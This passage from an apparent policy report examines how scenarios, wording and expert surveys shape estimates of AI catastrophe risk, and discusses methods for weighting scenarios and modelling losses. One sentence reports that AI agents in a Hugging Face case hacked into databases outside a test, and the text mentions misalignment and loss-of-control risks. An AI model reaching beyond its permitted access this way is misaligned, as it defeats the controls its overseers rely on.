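But each forecaster saw only one version of the question, so none of them contradicted themselves. Poland's government had declared martial law seven months earlier, and the mention of an invasion may have reminded the second group of a real danger that the first had overlooked. In that case the first group's estimate was too low, and the scenario partly corrected the error. The two averages cannot both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which was wrong. The two countries kept their diplomatic relations in 1983, but that does little to settle the question because both groups had put the chance of a break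 below 1%.

People also make the mistake when they can see both options. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students that a health survey had picked a man at random, and asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. Fifty-eight percent chose the second option. When the age was that of a second, unrelated man, only 29% of a new group of 90 made the mistake. Much of the mistake therefore came from the causal link between age and heart attacks, and AI scenarios consist largely of causal links.

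Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman described a businessman with a smuggling conviction who was under police investigation, then asked students to rank several possible findings. When one of the findings was that he had killed an employee, 23% of students ranked it as more likely than drug addiction. When the same finding included a motive, that he wanted to stop the employee talking to the police, 50% did. They found that a motive raises the judged probability most reliably when it explains the act, seems fairly likely in itself and would not have occurred to the reader unprompted, and good scenario writers look for motives like this.

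Misunderstanding of the word "probable" cannot explain all of this. In another test, people bet on one of three sequences of red and green rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One sequence was the same as another but with an extra green added at the start, so it could win only if the shorter one did. Of the 125 people who played for real money, 65% bet on the longer one, whose mix of colours looked more like the die's.

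People avoid the error more easily when someone points out the logic. Tversky and Kahneman showed another 88 students only the original and the copy, with one argument for each, and 76% picked the correct argument. People also make far fewer such errors when the question asks for a number of cases, such as how many men out of 100, instead of a probability. Someone collecting estimates for an AI scenario could therefore ask each expert first about the outcome, then about the outcome by this particular route, with both answers on the same page. If the second number is higher, the expert has to change one of them.

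### Imagining an outcome

Imagining an event may be enough to make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978, *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*) asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning then rated his chances higher than those who imagined Ford winning did.

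In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game. Predictions of the team's win-loss record showed no such effect.

Carroll also asked some of the students to explain the imagined event, but this made no further difference. He attributed the results to the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge an event's likelihood by how easily it comes to mind. The Poland result may have depended on a plausible cause, whereas imagining the outcome was enough to change the judgement of Carroll's students.

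Imagining can also affect what people do. Homeowners who had pictured themselves enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe. Players in RAND's crisis games spent two hours in an imagined AI crisis, which is much more absorbing than a student picturing an election result. An organiser who wants the players' probabilities should collect them before and after the game, since the second set alone could not show how much the game had changed their estimates.

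### Listing more ways for something to happen

People usually give a higher total probability to an event when they consider its possible causes one by one. Psychologists call this "unpacking". When people are asked about a general category, they tend to think of only a few of the things in it.

Tversky and Kahneman asked people how many seven-letter words ending in "-ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and the median answer was 13.4. Another group, asked about seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter, gave a median answer of 4.7. Every seven-letter word ending in "-ing" has "n" as its sixth letter, but it is much easier to think of examples from the ending.

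In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein studied the same problem with fault trees, diagrams of the ways a system can fail. Their diagram listed reasons why a car might not start. When the researchers removed some of the main branches, people should have moved the missing probability into the branch for all other problems, but they moved far too little of it, largely forgetting the causes that the diagram left out.

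Suppose an official puts the chance of a serious AI-related power failure next year at 2%. A colleague then asks about five separate routes to such a failure, and the official gives each 1%. If the routes cannot happen together, the total is 5%. This raises the grid programme's estimated yearly benefit from £200m to £500m without any new evidence.

The higher figure may be better if the first answer missed three of the routes. But people are also reluctant to give a named danger a probability as small as one in 10,000. If the colleague had listed 20 far-fetched routes and the official had given each 0.5%, the total would have been 10%. An AI report with a long list of threats can raise readers' estimates for either reason. One check is to have a second group estimate the total directly, then ask both groups to explain the gap.

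Scenarios can also direct attention to the wrong kind of risk. Tversky and Kahneman warn that scenarios favour outcomes reached through a chain of likely steps over equally probable outcomes that could happen in many unlikely ways. A plan with five steps that each have an 87% chance of success will work about half the time. A system with 14 independent weak points, each with a 5% chance of failing, will also break down about half the time, but the plan's success makes a much better story.

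### When a frightening outcome crowds out its probability

A planner might have an accurate probability and still ignore it. Rottenstreich and Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid the risk of an electric shock in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001). The amount was nearly the same for a 1% chance of a shock as for a 99% chance.

This experiment is the closest laboratory analogue to a budget that ignores probability. The grid programme would be worth £100m a year if the annual chance of attack were 1%, and £9.9bn if it were 99%. A ministry that behaved like the people in the experiment would spend nearly the same amount in either case.

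Rottenstreich and Hsee explain the result by how much emotion an outcome arouses. In their account, people react strongly when the probability of an emotional outcome rises from zero to a small value, and again when the outcome becomes certain, but they hardly notice changes in between. When the outcome is the loss of a small sum of money, people respond more in proportion to its probability.

Another of their experiments did not replicate. They asked 40 people to choose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When the prize was certain, 35% chose the kiss, and when there was a 1% chance of getting it, 70% did. This fits the theory, because the more emotional prize loses less of its appeal as it becomes unlikely. *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018), which repeated well-known psychology experiments at many sites, gave 7,218 people the same choice. This time 51% chose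 the kiss when it was certain and 47% when it was unlikely, a small difference in the opposite direction.

That replication did not test payments to avoid a shock, so the result most relevant to budgets could still be sound. But the failure weakens the general theory that made the shock result convincing. In another study, 37 people chose between gambles with electric shocks as the outcome. They misjudged probabilities about as much as people do when choosing between imaginary losses of money, which suggests that fear of a shock may not have an unusually strong effect on judgement.

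Paying to avoid one's own pain also differs from spending public money. A minister has analysts, a limited budget and rivals who want the same funds for floods or hospitals. These experiments are too weak to show that governments spend as much on a 1% risk as on a 99% one, but they are a good reason to put the probability next to the description of the harm and to ask what the programme would be worth if the probability were ten times lower.

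### Words for probabilities

When a report gives a probability in words, readers have to work out what number it means. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines its terms, and "very likely" means a chance of more than 90%. David Budescu, a psychologist at Fordham University, and his colleagues tested how ordinary people in 24 countries understood such terms in IPCC sentences. According to Fordham University, a small minority read "very likely" as the IPCC intended, and the vast majority took it to mean around 70%.

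Readers generally took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. This weakens warnings about likely outcomes, which was Budescu's concern about climate change, but strengthens warnings about rare disasters. If an AI report uses "very unlikely" to mean 1% and a reader takes it to mean 20%, the apparent value of the grid programme rises from £100m to £2bn a year.

In an earlier American experiment, people's interpretations also varied with their politics and their views on climate change. Two officials could therefore agree with the same sentence but have quite different probabilities in mind.

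Printing the numerical range beside the words helped. Fordham University reports that for the most extreme words, it doubled the share of readers whose interpretation matched the IPCC's. But Verma, Howgego and Padma report that only 40% of answers matched when people could see the numbers. Budescu told them that some people may have been unable to set aside their own views about the climate, although the researchers had stressed that they were not asking for opinions.

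That explanation seems plausible, and it would apply at least as much to AI, where many readers have already decided whether the danger is real. It also means that readers do not adopt a report's probability as their own. A planning team can deal with this by asking members to write down both the report's estimate and their own.

In advice to the IPCC, Budescu (2016) proposed letting authors give a narrower range than the standard one when the evidence allows it. If "likely" normally meant 60–85%, for example, they could write "likely (65–75%)". This would be especially useful for extreme scenarios, because a phrase like "very unlikely" covers both a 5% chance and a one-in-a-million chance.

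### What scenarios do to experts' plans

Tversky and Kahneman thought planners could use scenarios to stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and help set bounds on its probability. But they objected to using a scenario as the main way to estimate that probability.

There is little experimental evidence on whether scenarios make planners less overconfident. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, found only three earlier experiments on how scenarios affect managerial judgement, all with students. In one, MBA students gave wider ranges around their forecasts after using scenarios, which suggests they had become less confident. In another, psychology undergraduates became more confident than a control group. The third found that scenarios made people less sensitive to how a problem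 was worded.

Phadnis and colleagues ran three one-day workshops at American transport agencies, where experts judged investments for the next 30 years, such as roads, railway lines and ports. The experts included company owners, transport executives and government planners, and the agencies intended to use their advice.

Each expert first answered a questionnaire on whether the agency should make each investment. The researchers then randomly assigned experts to one of three or four scenarios, balancing the groups by type of employer. Each group read its scenario, watched a video about it, discussed it and voted on which investments would be useful or wasteful in that future. Everyone then answered the questionnaire again. After lunch the groups presented their scenarios to each other, and the experts answered the questionnaire a third time.

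In the second workshop, held at an ocean port, 71% of judgements changed in recommendation or confidence after a single scenario. Of the changed judgements about investments the group had found useful in its scenario, 63% became more favourable, compared with 47% of all changed judgements. Of those about investments the group had found wasteful, 69% became less favourable, compared with 53% overall.

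This looks like a mistake. The scenarios were assigned at random, so being given one was no evidence that it was likelier than the others. The questions were about what the agency should do in the real world, but the experts' answers shifted towards whatever suited the scenario they had read. A scenario can, however, teach an expert something about ports that holds in any future. A finance ministry that reads one AI report before setting its budget is in much the same position as an expert who has seen only one scenario.

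Experts who were already certain were less likely to change their minds. At the port, they changed 37% of their judgements. They may have kept the rest because of well-founded knowledge or stubbornness, and the study's results don't show which.

Seeing all the scenarios had a different effect. At the port, 69% of individual judgements changed, but average confidence was 81% both before and after. In the first workshop, at a state transport department, the overall distribution of confidence did not change significantly either, so the scenarios did not reduce overconfidence in either case.

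The experts did become more willing to keep their options open. In the third workshop, 27 experts at a federal agency chose how to fund 13 kinds of infrastructure. Their choices ranged from committing to specific projects, the least flexible option, to setting money aside for a whole category, the most flexible.

| Choice | Before the scenarios | After several scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Least flexible option | 65% | 50% |
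| Second most flexible option | 12% | 23% |
| Most flexible option | 7% | 11% |

The experts still chose the least flexible option half the time. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the experts may have thought American infrastructure was in such poor condition that it needed immediate work under any scenario.

The workshops had no control group, because the agencies needed everyone's advice. Some people would have changed their answers on a second questionnaire anyway, and a day of discussion with other experts might have changed them without any scenario. The people whose judgements the researchers were tracking also voted on which investments were useful. Random assignment makes the effect of a single scenario fairly believable, but there was no such comparison for the shift towards flexibility.

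Flexibility can also delay action, because money set aside for ports in general builds nothing until somebody chooses a project. A similar shift toward flexibility would still help a ministry facing several possible AI futures, since a plan that can expand after a warning often does better than a large commitment made now. For encouraging that shift, several contrasting scenarios seem much safer than one, provided that readers see them before they settle on an answer.

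### The Citrini scenario and the stock market

None of these experiments used an AI scenario. In February 2026, however, investors read one, and share prices fell the next day.

On Sunday 22 February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", co-written with the investor Alap Shah. It takes the form of a memo from June 2028, after AI agents have replaced large numbers of white-collar workers. According to Invezz's summary, *Citrini research* (2026), unemployment in the scenario has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38% from its October 2026 peak. Workers who lose their jobs spend less, which threatens private lenders and the $13tn mortgage market.

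OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* reproduces a preface that describes the text as "a scenario, not a prediction". Its stated aims were to model a possibility that others had neglected and to leave readers better prepared for unlikely losses.

*Global Intelligence Crisis Takes the Market Down* (DePorre, 2026) reports that on Monday the Dow Jones index of 30 large American companies fell by more than 800 points and only 27% of stocks rose. The index was above 40,000, so it fell by less than 2%. Oninvest's *A 38% stock crash and a ghost GDP* reports that all the shares named in the scenario fell by several per cent.

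DePorre called the scenario the primary reason for the selling, but added that the market was already nervous after AI fears had hit a series of industries. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) more cautiously suggested that this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". It also noted that AI worries had set off several waves of selling over the previous year.

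Even if the scenario caused the fall, investors need not have thought it likely. Suppose a company's shares would lose 40% of their value in a crisis like the one Citrini described. An investor who raised their estimate of its probability by five percentage points would value the shares 2% lower. A fall of that size could be a reasonable response to a danger investors had overlooked, or an overreaction to a good story, as in the Poland experiment. Some investors may have dismissed the scenario but sold because they expected others to sell.

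The investor Michael Burry, known for betting on falling prices, praised the scenario, while some analysts and technology executives told the press it was unrealistic. By Thursday the trading firm Citadel Securities had published a rebuttal. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarised it as a charge that the scenario's authors did not understand basic macroeconomics.

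The fall in the named shares is weaker evidence of the scenario's effect than it looks, because Citrini chose companies that seemed vulnerable to AI, and their shares would probably have fallen on any day when investors were worried about AI. A better test would compare them with equally vulnerable companies that the scenario did not mention, and check whether prices began to move before or after traders had read it.

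## Putting probabilities on extreme AI scenarios

Several groups have asked specialists, forecasters and the public how likely an AI catastrophe is. The answers range from about one in a million to more than one in three. They differ partly because the surveys cover different events, but much of the spread remains when people answer the same question.

### A panel of 272 specialists

In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study with 272 AI specialists from 37 countries. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

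The specialists considered 24 risks, from fraud and loss of privacy to AI-assisted weapons and systems that pursue the wrong goals. For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years. MIT FutureTech has published the definitions, which cover ten kinds of harm, including these three:

| Level | Deaths | Direct financial loss | Democratic norms |
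|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None | Under $10,000 | No more than minor violations |
| Minor | None | $10,000–$1m | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1–99 | $1m–$100m | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million | $100m–$10bn | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million | Over $100bn | Global democratic collapse |

If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, the experts rated it by the most severe. An AI failure that cost $100bn and killed nobody therefore counted as a catastrophe, as did one that killed more than a million people. At $10m a life, a figure in line with American government practice, a million deaths would be a loss of $10tn, a hundred times the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues accept that the thresholds may not be equivalent. They first set the financial threshold at $10bn, but raised it after a pilot because some of the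 risks already cost more than that every year.

The experts gave estimates for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations continue their existing practices but add no new safeguards against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual. With mitigations, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%.

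| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment (systems with the wrong goals) | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 16.6% | 7% |

These probabilities are high. The UK's National Risk Register gives a five-year probability of 5–25% to a pandemic in which up to half the population falls ill, and the panel would put all 24 AI risks at least that high. But the panel's estimates also cover less severe events, since a loss of $100bn anywhere in the world meets its lowest financial threshold for catastrophe.

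Saeri and colleagues warn against adding up the risks, because they never asked for the combined probability and the catastrophes are probably correlated. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. The categories also overlap. For example, an AI system that helped somebody make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

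The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 16.9–26.4% for dangerous capabilities. The interval shows how precisely the survey measured the panel's average, not how large or small the risk could be. A bigger panel of similar people would narrow the interval, but its members would be no better at predicting catastrophes.

The panel may also worry more than other experts would. Some members volunteered or were recruited through colleagues. Each member rated only risks in their own field, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. The members were specialists in AI risk with no tested record as forecasters.

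The fall from 21.5% to 12% shows that the panel thought some mitigations would help. It resembles *r* in the spending formula, the share of a risk that a programme removes, but it doesn't show what a particular £200m programme would achieve. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept their description of the mitigations brief, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

### Different questions and different people

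The panel's figures are far higher than those from a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions. The participants were specialists and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. Saeri and colleagues report tournament estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. But the tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of about 800 million people, a tenth of humanity, while the panel's threshold was a million deaths or a cost of $100bn. Somebody could consistently accept both sets of figures, because far more events could meet the panel's threshold.

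In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) describes a newer project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems make the forecasts. The forecast chance of AI killing about a billion people is under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. The project also covers losses as small as a thousand lives, so people may be able to check some of the forecasts.

*Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* reports betting-market odds for a disaster closer to the Delphi threshold. Users of the website Manifold gave a 32% chance, before 2030, to a disaster with at least a million deaths or $100bn of damage directly attributable to AI. Few people had bet on most of the related questions, and some of the prices were inconsistent. For example, users gave a 56% chance of AI killing at least 10,000 people but a 55% chance of it killing at least 1,000.

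Two forecasts can also give the same percentage for different periods. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) reports that a researcher at Anthropic put the chance of AI killing everyone by 2030 at more than 10%. Harford quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the same company, as giving more than 10% within the next decade. A 10% risk works out to about 1% a year over ten years and 2.6% a year over four.

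The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. In its survey from May and June 2026, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, both groups thought a major AI-driven harm event more likely than not by 2050. This is consistent with a small probability of losing a tenth of humanity, because a major event can be far smaller than that. For many questions, forecasters had to assume a particular pace of AI progress, which helps separate the risk that rapid progress adds from the risk that exists anyway.

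In the panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), members predicted what share of the panel would choose each of several scenarios as the best description of AI in 2030. The average prediction for the scenario with the fastest progress was 23%. The report at first presented this as the scenario's probability, but the Institute changed the wording after readers objected. The predicted share doesn't give the scenario's probability, because somebody certain that 23% of the panel would choose the scenario would give the same answer as somebody who saw a 23% chance of everyone choosing it.

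Korinek and colleagues surveyed American adults, who typically gave answers close to the "substantial" economic scenario. But a person's central expectation doesn't show how likely they think the extreme scenario is.

People disagree widely even when they answer the same question. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, and the specialists' was about 3%. A comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* gives the 5th and 95th percentiles of the tournament's answers as roughly one in a million and 37%. At a summit in February 2026, 59 AI safety leaders gave a median of 25%, although their question also counted permanent human disempowerment. None of them answered below 5%, which is above the median of either tournament group.

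For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and asked them to work out why. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. A scenario in which AI permanently ruins humanity's future is an unlikely but ordinary planning case for the concerned group, and an extremely improbable one for the sceptics.

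A ministry that wants one number from the two groups has to choose how to combine their estimates. The ordinary average is about 10%, while the geometric mean, which treats a tenfold difference the same at any level, is 1.5%. If the ministry gives each group an even chance of being right, it should use 10% in an expected-loss calculation. That number depends almost entirely on the concerned group's estimate, and halving the sceptics' estimate would hardly change it.

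Individual experts are often very unsure too. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in the forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. A chart that shows only the experts' central estimates leaves out that uncertainty.

The wording of a question can affect probability estimates more than the choice of expert does. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, people who answered with a percentage gave human extinction by 2100 a median probability of 5%. When asked for a "1 in X" chance instead, respondents gave a median of roughly 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower.

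Disagreement about AI's danger is only partly disagreement about how fast AI will progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert and nine years earlier than the public. Yet in the earlier tournament, superforecasters gave much lower estimates of catastrophe than the specialists did.

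### The case against the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024) that governments should not base policy on estimates of extinction risk. They write that a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and that none of them works for extinction risk from AI.

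One basis for estimating a probability is past experience. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, called a reference class. Choosing a different class might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. People have proposed animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as reference classes for AI extinction, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that neither provides evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

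A forecaster could also use a tested theory. No asteroid has caused human extinction, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how the frequency falls with size. They can then use physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. AI risk depends on technical progress and government behavior, and no comparable theory covers either.

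The remaining method is judgement. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction ranged from 0.25% to 12%, and three-quarters of superforecasters answered 1% or less. The participants' written reasons contained a lot of speculation and few quantitative models. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in The Irish Times that predictions vary this widely because people are clueless.

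Forecasters who have no model to support their estimates can sometimes cite their track record instead. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record can't be used to tell whether a forecaster overestimates very small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. On an ordinary mix of questions, it would take around 100 million forecasts to tell the two apart with one common scoring rule, and a trillion with another.

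This is an overstatement. The numbers are so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, mostly about fairly likely events, and luck on those questions hides the difference between them. If both answered the same questions, all about independent events with a true probability below 1%, about 1,100 questions would be enough under the first rule. If the true probabilities were closer to one in a million, 300 would be enough. A forecaster who said 1% every time would expect three of the 300 events to happen, and if those forecasts were right, there would be only a 5% chance that none did.

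Gathering hundreds of independent questions about rare AI events would still be hard. A good record on them would not prove that the forecaster could predict extinction, so the objection about reference classes remains.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring rules can also discourage very low estimates, since one of the main rules gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens.

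Their other objection is political. A state that restricts people's freedom, for example by stopping companies from releasing AI models openly, owes those people a justification they could reasonably accept, and a guess is not such a justification, even if many people share it.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* clarifies in a 2026 preface that its argument is about existential risk, not forecasting in general. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, and he and Kapoor support forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects. Their argument is therefore much weaker against estimates of AI-assisted cybercrime, for which analysts have years of data, than against estimates of extinction.

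A late-2026 essay in the Breakthrough Journal objects to these forecasts' focus on extinction. Its writers, who have spent much of their careers criticising apocalyptic environmental claims, say they have no special expertise in AI. They point to a 2025 RAND study that ruled out nuclear war as a route to extinction because there are too few usable warheads, even though such a war could kill hundreds of millions or billions of people. A planner who considered only threats that could cause extinction would therefore leave out nuclear war, one of the worst threats. The writers recommend examining how each catastrophe could happen and the assumptions behind that account, and expect most of the new risks to resemble old ones.

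That is good advice for anyone writing a scenario. The essay is less convincing when it treats recent incidents as less serious because they happened in training or testing. In the Hugging Face case it discusses, the agents hacked into databases outside the test.

Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* gives an example of the examination these critics want. In 1942, Manhattan Project scientists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated whether the reaction could release energy faster than the air would lose it, and found that it could not. But they had a physical theory to calculate with, which Narayanan and Kapoor say AI forecasters lack.

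### What a budget implies

A government that rejects every estimate still has to approve or refuse a programme. If it refuses the £200m grid programme described earlier, which would cut the risk of a £100bn loss by a tenth, it acts as though the annual probability of that loss were below 2%. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that scenarios without estimates cannot support real trade-offs. The podcast host Liron Shapira claims in *14-Year-Old Forecaster Challenges My P(Doom)* that nobody can opt out of assigning probabilities.

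The implied probability is only a limit, and it depends on everything else in the calculation. For example, a minister who rejects the programme might believe that the attack is likely but that the programme would not help. Calculating the implied probability does not show that it is right, but it does give people a definite figure to argue about.

Narayanan and Kapoor propose that governments choose policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. This works for measures with other benefits, such as better defences against ordinary cybercrime. But it rules out any measure whose only benefit is preventing an AI catastrophe, however little it costs, so these measures get the same budget as they would if the probability of catastrophe were zero.

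A reader of the essay objected that if the forecasts are as unreliable as Narayanan and Kapoor say, the two have little basis for claiming that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. They answer that people who want to restrict others' freedom carry the burden of proof. That is a reasonable answer when the proposal is a ban on open models. It is a weaker argument against a research grant, which costs taxpayers money but doesn't restrict what anyone can build.

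Some disagreements about probability also make little practical difference. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a reader of Hanania argued that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same policy of reducing the risk by several orders of magnitude. That seems right for cheap measures, but it fails for expensive ones, and it doesn't help with a gap as wide as that between 0.12% and 20%.

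*We're all going to die?*, an essay on international relations, accepts percentages if readers treat them as degrees of personal confidence, not lottery odds. This is probably the best way to treat an extinction estimate. Such an estimate can support a modest, reversible budget, but a costly or coercive policy needs reasons that would persuade someone who does not share the forecaster's instincts.

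### Weighting scenarios to fit a forecast

Central banks have long produced scenarios and probabilities without connecting them. Adrian, Giannone and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy*, reproduce two charts from the Federal Reserve's December 2018 briefing for the committee that sets American interest rates. One shows how the economy would develop in a financial recession, a foreign slowdown and other scenarios, without giving their probabilities. The other gives probabilities for growth but does not show what might cause a bad year.

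Their method for joining the two, Scenario Synthesis, treats each scenario as a probability distribution over the results that could follow if its assumptions held. It then searches for weights that make the combined scenarios consistent with an overall forecast, called the reference distribution.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a ministry has three AI scenarios, and a panel of forecasters has supplied the reference distribution for losses over five years.

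| Loss | Mild | Severe | Extreme | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under £10bn | 90% | 30% | 0% | 76.5% |
| £10bn–£100bn | 10% | 50% | 20% | 16.5% |
| Over £100bn | 0% | 20% | 80% | 7.0% |

If the weights of the three scenarios are *m*, *s* and *e*, matching each row of the table gives three equations:

0.9*m* + 0.3*s* = 0.765

0.1*m* + 0.5*s* + 0.2*e* = 0.165

0.2*s* + 0.8*e* = 0.07

The only solution is 80% for the mild scenario, 15% for the severe one and 5% for the extreme one. The chance of a loss over £100bn is 7%, more than the extreme scenario's 5%, because the severe scenario contributes three percentage points (15% × 20%). A ministry that prepared only for the extreme scenario would overlook nearly half of the risk of a loss that large.

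With this approach, the weight given to a range of losses doesn't depend on how many scenarios fall within it. If an analyst splits the extreme scenario into five versions with the same range of losses, their combined weight is still 5%.

It can also show that the set of scenarios is inadequate. Suppose the panel had instead given probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%. Only the mild scenario gives the middle range a chance as low as 10%, so a mixture can match that figure only by putting all the weight on the mild scenario. But the mild scenario gives no chance of a loss over £100bn, and the panel gives 10%. No weights fit, so the ministry must add another scenario or question the forecast.

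The weight of the extreme scenario is very sensitive to the reference distribution. If the panel had given the three ranges probabilities of 80.1%, 16.1% and 3.8%, the weight would have been 1%. Lowering the chance of a very large loss by less than half would therefore have cut the weight by four-fifths.

The Federal Reserve can build its distribution for economic growth from decades of forecast errors, but a ministry assessing AI catastrophes would have to use surveys like the ones above and would get a different set of weights from each group of experts. The method would still stop the ministry from quoting scenario probabilities that contradict its own forecast.

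### Separating writers from underwriters

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) starts from a different problem, which is that many of the worst AI events may be ones nobody has thought of. It divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those people have only imagined, and those nobody has imagined. Analysts who rely on past losses consider only the first group.

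One proposed process divides the work among three groups. One team writes detailed catastrophe scenarios, including what causes each catastrophe and what might limit the damage. Insurance underwriters, working independently of that team, then estimate how likely each event is and how much it would cost. Decision makers combine the results, and the process repeats.

American terrorism insurance provides a partial precedent. In 2024 the government asked insurers to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers if a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT and a stated quantity of radioactive caesium exploded at a named street corner in Atlanta. This covers only half of the underwriters' job, because the request quoted in the paper did not include estimating how likely the bomb was.

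The underlying mathematics is standard in insurance. Events arrive at random at some average rate, each causes a loss of random size, and the average yearly loss is the rate multiplied by the average loss. Suppose underwriters assess three AI events as follows:

| Event | Annual chance | Loss | Average yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 50 | £2bn | £40m |
| B | 1 in 200 | £20bn | £100m |
| C | 1 in 1,000 | £200bn | £200m |

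The total is £340m a year. If the writers add a fourth event with a 1 in 500 chance and a loss of £100bn, the total rises to £540m. In Scenario Synthesis, a new scenario only redistributes a fixed amount of probability, but here it raises the total. That increase is correct only if the event is new, rather than one already counted with different details.

Keeping the two teams apart should help, because a writer who has spent weeks writing about a catastrophe has a reason to think it likely. This protection is only partial, because the underwriters still read the story, and experiments suggest that a detailed description can raise a reader's probability estimate even when someone else wrote it. Carpenter and colleagues argue that the process can also reduce excessive pessimism, because someone has to assign implausible stories a suitably low probability.

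### Estimating a risk step by step

SaferAI, which researches AI risk management, breaks each scenario into steps and estimates them separately. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this approach to cybercrime. The team chooses a scenario, sets out the steps from attacker to damage, and uses past attacks and threat reports to estimate the risk when attackers use little or no AI. It then chooses indicators of how much AI helps attackers and estimates AI's effect on each step. Finally, it combines the estimates in a computer simulation that draws thousands of possible values for each quantity.

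In a hypothetical case, 20 criminal groups each make ten attacks a year, 2% of the attacks succeed and each success costs the victim £5m, so the yearly loss is £20m. If AI raises the number of attacks per group to 15 and the success rate to 3%, the loss rises to £45m. AI is then responsible for the extra £25m, which is the part of the loss that a programme against AI misuse can hope to reduce.

Errors in the four quantities compound. Suppose each quantity has a 90% chance of lying within a factor of three of its estimate and the errors are lognormal. If the errors are independent, the total has a 90% chance of lying within a factor of nine, so the 90% range around the £45m estimate is £5m to £405m. If all four are wrong in the same direction by the same proportion, the factor is 81. Touzet and colleagues complain that published work tends to overlook such links between the steps.

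*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a small check on the experts who review the estimates. The team inserted false figures into the material for one cybersecurity reviewer, who argued that three of them were wrong. This result is mildly encouraging, but it comes from a single reviewer in a field with many past cases. For loss of control over AI, the method has no ordinary baseline, because the risk does not exist without AI.

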